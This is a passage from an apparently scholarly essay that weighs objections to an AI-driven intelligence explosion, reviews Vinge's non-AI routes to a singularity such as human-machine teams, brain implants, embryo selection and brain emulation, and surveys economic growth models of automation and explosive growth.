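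In his reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had ignored its arguments. One of those arguments is that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome that specifies it contains a modest amount of information and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. That limits the complexity of the starting design, but it doesn't show how to build a brain from it, which can be very hard without knowing what the parts of the design do.

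Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves's answer was that a simulation still needs the right rules for its parts. Machine learning is a better counterexample, because the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on tests of human abilities came from training large networks on data, not from a detailed theory of human cognition. Good also thought that people would need to understand more about the brain or human thought, although he guessed correctly that artificial neural circuitry would be important.

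So the complexity brake may slow brain science a great deal without slowing AI as much. Whether AI research faces a similar brake is a separate question, and it matters more for the intelligence explosion.

### Objections to an explosion

The AI researcher Toby Walsh and the philosopher David Thorstad question whether strong AI would be enough to produce a singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would grow exponentially. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but challenged the assumptions about growth after that.

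Walsh argues that speed is not the same as intelligence, using Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to anyone who expects faster processors to produce intelligence by themselves. It is weaker against a machine that can already do research, because running it faster lets it do more thinking in the same time. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be close to superintelligent in practice, even if it were no more intelligent than they were.

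**Human intelligence may not be a tipping point.** Walsh asks why runaway growth should begin at the human level, and whether that means an average person or the cleverest person ever. He adds that assuming people are intelligent enough to start the process begs the question. But the extension premise begins with "if there is AI", so it applies only if people have already managed to build AI. The question about levels is harder to answer. An average person can't design a better AI system, and a machine that only matched an average person might not be able to either. Strong AI that matched specialists in their own fields would have a much better chance.

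Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that doing a task is different from getting better at learning. A system that learns to recognise speech does not learn to improve its learning algorithm, and people find it much easier to master a new skill than to become better learners in general. He could say in 2016 that every improvement to deep learning had come from human effort, but AI systems now contribute to AI research, so that evidence is out of date. A machine that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks should also be able to do AI research, just as people do without rewiring their own brains. That is enough for machines to start improving machines, but it doesn't show how quickly they would improve.

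**The returns may diminish.** This is the most serious objection because it challenges the proportionality thesis. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more money and labour as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that better researchers can't remove the problem, since the remaining discoveries are harder for anyone.

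Chalmers has two replies. More intelligent systems might find new methods instead of just improving old ones, and small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people produce. His example is Turing, who helped create the computer, whereas an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also points out that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but worse at designing machines, so the example doesn't show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

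A better reply is that harder discoveries need not slow progress if research effort grows fast enough. Human research adds effort by hiring and training more people, whereas in an intelligence explosion each improvement would itself increase the number or ability of the researchers. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery, and neither Good's argument nor the fishing analogy can settle that.

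A similar argument about teaching shows how easily the loop could fail. A teacher in Berkeley suggested to Chalmers that a "superteacher" could train better teachers, who would train still better ones, until there was a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Machines that design other machines might escape the brain's limits, but the ability to improve the next generation is not enough by itself to cause an explosion.

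**More computing power may bring only modest gains.** Thorstad cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But the chess and Go results depend on the scale. Ratings in both games are logarithmic, and every extra 400 chess points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Walsh and Chalmers admit that the same problem affects intelligence, since rescaling the measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth. Avoiding this would require measuring growth by what the machines can do.

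**There are limits and bottlenecks.** Walsh notes that physics limits every machine, that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve well, and that intelligence itself may have limits not far above ours. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum. A superintelligence also only has to be far better than people at the problems that can be solved. But a process can slow down well before it reaches an ultimate limit. Thorstad points out that if one-tenth of a computation doesn't speed up, the whole becomes at most ten times faster, even if the rest speeds up enormously. New chip factories and power stations also take time to build, even if machines design them instantly.

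**Claims of explosive growth need strong evidence.** Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population reached infinity in 2026. Advocates of an explosion must show that growth in machine intelligence would continue through many orders of magnitude.

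The claim is more extraordinary if the explosion is supposed to happen quickly. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and he treats such exponential growth as often too slow for an explosion. But 20 years fits Chalmers's "within decades". Thorstad's case is strongest against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the jump to superintelligence would very likely take between minutes and a few years. Chalmers's version allows slower growth, but it still requires the gains to continue.

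### Strong AI without an explosion

These objections show that Good was not justified in calling an explosion unquestionable, though they don't show that it is impossible, or even unlikely, once strong AI exists. The proportionality thesis could be false, and even if it were true, people or machines could stop the process. In either case, strong AI would exist without a singularity.

Such a world might still contain machines more intelligent than any person. In the example where the gains halve each time, a machine that began at the level of the best human researcher would end up about 21% above it. Walsh thought people might build superhuman machines without runaway growth, by programming much of them "painfully ourselves". Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, also believes people can build digital minds that reason at or above the human level, though he expects this to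 be harder than many forecasters suppose. He would call their arrival "a big deal" but not a singularity.

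## Vinge's routes to a singularity without artificial intelligence

If strong AI might not cause a singularity, something else might. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it could come about:

1. People build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
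2. Large computer networks and their users "wake up" together as a superhuman entity.
3. Links between people and computers become so close that the users reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Only the computers in the first route are plainly AI. The variety of routes made Vinge more confident that the singularity would happen, because it still could if one approach failed. In a later talk, Vinge (2010) called the range of projects that might lead to the singularity one of the strongest arguments that it would happen.

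Write I for "superhuman intelligence exists". Vinge holds that

S → I

so a singularity needs a superhuman mind of some kind. To get from there to the claim that a singularity needs strong AI, someone would have to add that superhuman minds need strong AI too, and Vinge's list denies exactly that.

### Why amplification looked easier than AI

Vinge called the network and interface routes together "intelligence amplification". He thought it very likely that amplification would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Someone improving an interface only has to add to human intelligence, while an AI researcher has to work out what it is and then build all of it.

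He also thought amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. Every improvement in how people find and share information adds to natural intelligence, and he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. As a precedent, he cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, which were more primitive, and later did without them. That precedent also fits Chalmers's suspicion that enhancement would be only a first stage.

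### Fast progress without greater minds

Vinge distinguished his singularity from John von Neumann's. In Ulam's account of a conversation with von Neumann, accelerating progress was approaching a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress at a faster pace. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

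Molecular nanotechnology would build things atom by atom. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil asked whether it or strong AI would come first, and he thought each could help produce the other. Tiny machines could supply the computing hardware for strong AI and scan the brain in detail, while a strong AI could solve the design problems of nanotechnology. He guessed that full nanotechnology would arrive around 2025 and strong AI around 2029, but he expected strong AI to matter more because nanotechnology is powerful without being intelligent.

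The first of those dates has passed without a general assembler, a machine that could build almost anything from molecules, including copies of itself. If one existed, factories could multiply in weeks, and the economy might grow fast enough to count as a singularity in the broad sense. By Vinge's standard, that growth would still be a glut, because the people in charge would be no smarter than before.

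### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined a world where strong AI never arrives because nobody works out how to write the software. Large software projects fail in increasingly spectacular ways. Since no one can make good use of faster chips, demand for them falls, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow further progress. Hardware research then stagnates for lack of new computers to support it. People have very good entertainment and huge databases that they can't properly exploit. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams. In an earlier talk, he had suggested a law that would produce it, under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness.

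In this story the other routes seem to fail along with AI. Vinge wrote that developers would also fail to achieve advances that depend on "something like AI for their greatest success", such as nanotechnology assemblers. In his 1993 essay, he similarly wrote that if Searle or Penrose were right about machine minds, we might never see a singularity, because hardware progress would level off when nobody could automate the design work. By his own account, three of his four routes depend on better hardware. So although the essay presents AI as optional, it also suggests that most of the alternatives would stall without a good deal of automated design.

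This doesn't fully restore the second claim. The Age of Failed Dreams has one cause, bad software, which would ruin networks and interfaces as well as AI, so their failing together wouldn't show that the other routes need AI. "Something like AI" could also mean a collection of narrow programs for designing chips and molecules, well short of a general mind. The biological route depends least on computers, although Vinge expected biologists' databases to fill faster than anyone could analyse them. He thought that even without a singularity our species would eventually become something greater, perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years from now.

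The story does establish that the routes are not independent. Four independent routes would make a singularity much more likely than one would, but these four all depend on the same software, so they could fail together.

### Chess teams

Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments as one form of amplification. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who had lost to Deep Blue in 1997, introduced a version of this in 1998. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), human-machine teams outperformed both the best people and the best programs in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer playing alone.

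The advantage shrank as programs improved. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, cite tournament evidence that chess skill became a poorer predictor of a team's results once the programs were strong enough. Skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the programs mattered more. When a machine is far better at choosing moves, a person who overrules it is much more likely to worsen the move than improve it.

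In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a game he won by finding a rook move that led to a winning endgame. The programs of the time could not search far enough ahead to show that the move was winning. That was before the newest programs. When he won the 32nd world championship, he had only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Strong events now regularly end without a single win.

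Perfect play in chess may lead to a draw, in which case even a superhuman team could do no better, so all those draws don't prove that the human players contribute nothing. Science has no such obvious limit, so experiments on other kinds of work are a better guide.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Two questions about a team are easy to confuse. Let P(H) be a person's performance alone, P(A) the AI system's, and P(H+A) the team's. Ciancarini and Pareschi define

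augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation means that the machine helps the person. Synergy means that the team does better than either partner alone, and Vinge's route requires it. Without synergy, a team that includes a superhuman AI system could still be superhuman, but the system would do better by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers that had measured all three. It converted the 370 results to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), so that studies with different measures could be compared. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers.

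| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420, all on generative AI |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the comparison with the better partner | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

In both analyses the machine helped the person, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. The 2026 figure for synergy comes from only 171 of 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI system alone.

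The averages combine opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better than either partner when the person was the stronger one (g = 0.46) and worse than the AI system when the system was stronger (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same procedure for several tasks. At sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

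If that pattern holds, teaming people with machines works best while the machines are still weak, and people stop adding to the benefit as the machines improve. But people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, so some of the losses may come from dividing the work poorly. In the 2026 data, teams did better when people and AI systems handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation between studies and may have other causes.

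Some human-AI teams do achieve synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems make different mistakes, which cancel out.

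Of the results here, the diagnosis result comes closest to Vinge's network of machines and users. It shows that a mixed group can know more than its members, but people have long known this about committees and markets. Vinge said in 2005 that humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. If so, a superhuman entity of this kind has existed for centuries without causing an intelligence explosion. The internet has made the group larger and faster, but the productivity of chip research kept falling as the internet spread.

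Vinge also noted in 2010 that the human side of the network is limited to a few billion people, while the machines have far more room to grow. If the network kept getting more intelligent, a growing share of its intelligence would come from its machines, and at some point it would be hard to call this a route without AI.

### Brain interfaces

Vinge thought that a direct link into the brain carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits a second, but only with an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. He considered growing such a link in an animal embryo, so that the brain could develop around it.

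Today's implants are useful at well below 100 bits a second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and that one of them controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits a second within his first week. Able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a study in which a participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute.

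Speech implants are faster. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* follows a paralysed man who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He kept a full-time job and communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. If English carries roughly one bit per letter, as Claude Shannon estimated, that rate is about 5 bits a second. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits a second for the company's own implant, but this is a benchmark of the device, not the speed at which a patient communicates. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had used the implant to speak in real time.

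These devices restore lost abilities, but it isn't clear that a higher-bandwidth link would make a healthy person cleverer. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people type, move, perceive and remember at around 10 bits a second. This rate includes only information that changes the outcome of the task, so pressing the same key a little harder adds nothing. Our eyes already take in far more. More electrodes won't remove the bottleneck if it lies in how quickly the brain can choose what to do next.

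An implant could avoid the bottleneck by doing some of the thinking and passing on only its conclusions. Vinge liked the writer David Brin's idea of a computer that serves as an extra layer of cortex and supplies the processing power, while the biological part supplies desires and goals. But a computer that could do nearly all of a person's reasoning would be strong AI, or very close to it, even if it were implanted. Amplification avoids strong AI only if the brain still does much of the thinking, and then the brain's speed limits the whole system.

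### Genetic enhancement

Biology is the clearest route to a singularity without AI, since it needs no thinking machine. The most practical method so far is embryo selection, in which parents using IVF have several embryos tested and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence score.

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to about 11.5 IQ points, given good enough genetic prediction. Real predictors were much weaker, and in 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that the top-scoring embryo would exceed the average of its siblings by only about 2.5 points. At 25 years per generation, that is one point a decade, a third of the rate of the Flynn effect. Even 11.5 points per generation would be less than five points a decade.

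Scientists might speed this up by making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, then selecting again, which would fit several generations of selection into a few years in a laboratory. But an intelligence explosion requires the enhanced people to invent the next improvement, and they would first have to grow up and study. At 25 years per generation, this process might eventually produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive, but it would be very slow, and any strong AI built in the meantime would overtake it.

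### Brain emulation and Hanson's economy

Vinge's four routes did not include whole brain emulation, though in 2010 he mentioned "mind uploads" as a favourite of singularity enthusiasts. Emulating a brain would require a scan of it, a model of how each part behaves, and a computer powerful enough to run the model.

So far, scientists have done this only in part and for small brains. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and found about 500 million connections. A human brain has more than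 a million times that volume and around 86 billion neurons.

Another difficulty, besides size, is that a wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, how chemicals in the brain change its behaviour, or how it changes with learning. Biologists have had the wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but nearly forty years later they were still working on a faithful simulation of the worm.

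In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson worked out what might happen if emulation succeeded before anyone designed a human-level AI system. He calls an emulated person an em. His reasoning about growth goes roughly like this:

1. An em can do whatever mental work the scanned person could do, and robots can give it a body where it needs one.
2. A company that has one trained em can copy it, skills and all, for the price of a computer to run it on.
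3. The number of workers can therefore grow as fast as factories can build computers. In today's economy a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train.
4. Workers and machines would then multiply together, so neither would hold the other back.

Hanson estimated that such an economy might double about once a month, which would make it 4,096 times larger in a year. Ours takes about 15 years to double. Competition among so many copies would push their wages down to little more than the cost of running them. He expected the era to last perhaps a year or two before something else replaced it. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a person, so it would experience that time as many centuries.

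The monthly doubling depends on mines, power stations and chip factories keeping pace with demand from the ems. It also depends on cheap emulation, because almost nobody would copy an em that cost more to run than a person's salary.

Hanson doesn't assume that ems are more intelligent than the people they came from. His scenario is a singularity in the sense of a jump in growth, and it might not include an intelligence explosion. Vinge called a fast mind of human quality "weak superhumanity" and doubted it was a good guide to what a truly superior mind would do. Still, a million copies of the best brain scientists, each thinking a thousand times faster than before, would be well placed to improve their own design.

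### Whether an emulation is strong AI

Hanson's economy of ems is a strong candidate for a singularity without strong AI, unless ems count as strong AI, in which case it fits the second claim.

There are reasons not to count ems as AI. Nobody would have designed an em's mind, and the engineers who ran it might understand it no better than we understand our own. Its childhood, family and opinions would come from a particular person. Hanson contrasts ems with AI that people write as software, and he wrote the book partly because he thought ems might come first. Emulation and AI research also call for different skills, so AI research could fail completely while emulation succeeded. People who say "no singularity without strong AI" usually mean that a singularity depends on progress in AI research, and a singularity brought about by ems would prove them wrong.

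The case for including ems is simpler. An em runs on a machine and does everything its original could do, so it meets the definition of strong AI. That definition doesn't depend on where the design came from. It would be odd if it did, because modern AI systems also get much of their ability from human examples, and their makers don't fully understand them either. Chalmers counts emulations as AI for the same reason.

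Each of the three claims concerns what a machine can do, so an em counts as strong AI by definition, and Hanson's economy is not a counterexample to the second claim. This makes the second claim easier to defend but weaker than it sounds. It no longer implies that a singularity must depend on AI researchers, since brain scientists with good enough scanners could start one.

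## Growth models and whether every task must be automated

Economists use growth models to study runaway growth of the kind Hanson imagined in his economy of ems. With these models, they can ask whether machines would have to do everything people do before growth could run away, or only most of it.

### Why automation could speed up growth

According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, for about 10,000 years rising output increased the stocks of labour, capital and technology, which raised output further. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer brought extra workers. Growth in the leading economies then settled at a fairly steady rate. Machines that did people's work could restore the feedback, because a richer economy can build more machines.

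Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) put this idea into equations in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine, in which capital (machines, buildings and software) takes over tasks from labour. They start from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which output depends on many tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and after that capital can do it instead. Combining the tasks gives

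Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, which economists also call the stock of ideas. The exponent α is the share of tasks that machines do, with more important tasks counting for more. If α is 0.4, 10% more capital raises output by about 4%.

Extra output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output, whereas a fixed population can't be expanded this way. If technology improves at a rate of g a year and machines do a share α of tasks, output per person eventually grows at g/(1 − α). With g at 1%, that is about 1.7% a year when machines do 40% of the tasks and 5% when they do 80%. Automating more tasks makes growth faster but still steady, and the formula breaks down only when α reaches 1.

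### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues describe two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a fixed date, which makes it a finite-time singularity.

A Type I explosion can happen if machines do every task in producing goods. Labour then drops out of the formula, leaving Y = AK, and output grows at

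g + sA − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Since the level of technology is now part of the growth rate, every improvement makes growth faster.

A Type II explosion can happen if machines do every task in research. The rate at which new ideas arrive, written Ȧ, then depends only on capital and the existing stock of ideas:

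Ȧ = K A^φ

Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Ideas also raise output, which pays for more capital, so K and A grow together. Replacing K with A gives Ȧ = A^(1+φ). If φ is 1 and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. If φ is 0, growth is exponential. If φ is negative, the growth rate falls over time, even though machines do all the research.

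*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the fixed date as a sign that a factor the model leaves out must become dominant before then, though the model could still describe much of the rise.

### An explosion without complete automation

Aghion and colleagues also found that growth can explode while people still do some of the work. In this version,

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

Ȧ = K^β S^λ A^φ

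Here σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and β is the share of research tasks that machines do. S is the amount of human research effort, which stays fixed, and λ measures how much it contributes. A Type II explosion happens if

σβ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

and this can be true when both α and β are below 1.

The condition describes a loop between ideas and capital. If the stock of ideas rises by 1%, output rises, and investment eventually makes the capital stock σ/(1 − α) percent larger. Each extra 1% of capital eventually adds β/(1 − φ) percent to the stock of ideas. The product of these two ratios is the gain from one round of the loop, and if it is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

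In the simplest case, σ is 1 and φ is 0, and machines do the same share of tasks in factories as in laboratories:

| Share of tasks that machines do (α and β) | Extra capital from 1% more ideas | Extra ideas from that capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67% | 0.67% | Each round is smaller than the last, so there is no explosion |
| 60% | 2.5% | 1.5% | Each round is larger than the last, so growth explodes |

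The threshold here is 50%, but it rises if ideas get harder to find. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets φ at −2 in a similar equation, which would require machines to do more than 75% of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI might remove one cause of the difficulty, which is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. It would not help if the easy discoveries were running out.

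The condition in this result is correct, but the published proof contained a mistake, as Charles Jones acknowledges in a marked-up copy of the 2019 version. The economist Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025 Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found a neater proof that he wished he had thought of in 2017. Jones published this proof as *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026).

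If this model describes the economy correctly, runaway growth doesn't need strong AI. Machines that did 60% of the work could be enough, even if people kept doing the other 40% indefinitely.

But the model fits the past badly. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should both rise as machines take over more tasks. Machines took over many tasks in the twentieth century, yet both stayed fairly stable for most of it. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues prefer a different assumption about how tasks combine in production.

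### When one task holds up the rest

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. In the formulas above it is 1, so enough capital can always make up for scarce labour. If it is below 1, extra capital helps less and less, because the remaining human tasks limit output. For example, a restaurant with a hundred ovens and one waiter can serve only as many meals as the waiter can carry.

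Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and human labour has a tenth of the weight in production while capital has the rest. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.9/K + 0.1/L)

If capital and labour both start at 1, so does output. The table shows what happens as capital grows and labour stays the same, with the elasticity of 1 for comparison.

| Capital | Output with an elasticity of 0.5 | Output with an elasticity of 1 |
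|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 501 |
| Unlimited | 10 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited capital raises output at most tenfold, because the term 0.9/K shrinks toward zero while 0.1/L does not change.

Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for this limit. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become unlimited, and the elasticity is ε, output rises by a factor of

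(1 / (1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε))

With s at 0.9, the factor is about 2.7 for an elasticity of 0.3, 10 for 0.5 and 1,000 for 0.75. The factor grows without limit as the elasticity approaches 1.

Even a limited rise in output could bring very fast growth for a time. An economy that grew tenfold in ten years would grow by an average of 26% a year, which would be a singularity in the broad sense of a jump in growth. But it would not be a runaway, because growth would slow again as output neared the limit.

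Aghion and colleagues connect this to Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes much more productive, its goods get cheap, and people may spend a smaller share of their income on them, as happened with farming. The economy then depends increasingly on things that are essential but hard to improve. The fastest computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

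With an elasticity below 1, even nearly complete automation can leave growth steady. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, but growth settles at a constant rate and labour still earns about two-thirds of all income. Automating research tasks in the same way raises the growth rate without causing an explosion, because a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers.

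At the other extreme, an elasticity above 1 makes growth explode under fairly general conditions, even if machines take over no new tasks. Workers are then not essential, and accumulating capital is enough. People have accumulated capital for centuries without explosive growth, which is a good reason to doubt that the elasticity is above 1.

The need for strong AI depends on how easily other tasks can replace the bottleneck task. If they can replace it well enough, growth can run away while people still do a large share of the work. Otherwise, a single essential task that only people can do is enough to stop runaway growth. An economy can also remove a bottleneck by finding a way to do without the task.

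### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked in American data for signs of a coming explosion in growth. In his model, the economy uses labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, and information capital keeps getting more productive. Growth can explode without machines doing every task if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, because production then shifts steadily towards the input that is improving.

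Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. He proposed seven tests for a singularity, one based on what people buy and six based on how the economy produces goods and services.

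| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are people spending a larger share of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest? | 89 kinds of consumer spending, 1929–2012 | No. The share fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year |
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Studies and data available by January 2017 | Unclear. It was close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | 1890–2014 | No. It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
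| Is capital's share of income rising? | 1948–2015 | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Is capital growing faster and faster relative to output? | From 1960 | No. The ratio fell slowly |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | 1960–2012 | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate |
| Is productivity surging in other industries because statisticians are missing improvements in information technology? | To 2014 | No |

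In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%. If that share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach 80% around 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

He kept that as a tentative conclusion in his 2021 article, which presented the tests as a way to get early warning. The forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists two further tests from a later version. They showed that wage growth was slowing rather than accelerating, and that capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly. One commenter thought the results were evidence against a singularity soon, but objected that the data covered a fairly short period and the tests relied on a model with strong assumptions about technological change.

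Jones and Tonetti have newer figures for two of the tests. They put capital's share of income in American private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 80% around 2120. They also cite a 2025 study by Alwyn Young that estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. That would turn Nordhaus's unclear result into a negative one.

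The tests are better at detecting an explosion that has started than at ruling out a later one. Jones and Tonetti simulated one economy in which machines eventually do every task and another in which people always keep a small share of the tasks. Only the first economy explodes, but if automation continues at its historical pace, the two look the same for about 75 years.

### Growth models from 2025 and 2026

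An older survey by Trammell and Korinek, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, found models in which AI's effects range from negative growth to a Type II explosion. Much of the recent work is an attempt to narrow this range, either by fitting a model to history or by assuming strong AI and working out what follows.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. They attribute most of the gain to using machines for more tasks, because better machines for tasks already automated soon ran into bottlenecks.

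This estimate depends on how many tasks machines had taken over by each date, which nobody had recorded. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate it, a step they call heroic. In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. If automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT's estimates imply, that figure falls to 0.1.

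They compare three possible futures: people always keep 3% of the tasks, machines take over all of them by some date, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and try two speeds of automation.

If the economy automated at the historical speed of private business, growth would rise only from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people still had to do some essential tasks.

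At the computer industry's speed, growth still explodes if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, even though people keep doing some tasks right up to the explosion. So even with poor substitution, machines don't have to do everything before growth can run away, but the human share does have to shrink to almost nothing. If people permanently keep even 3% of the essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

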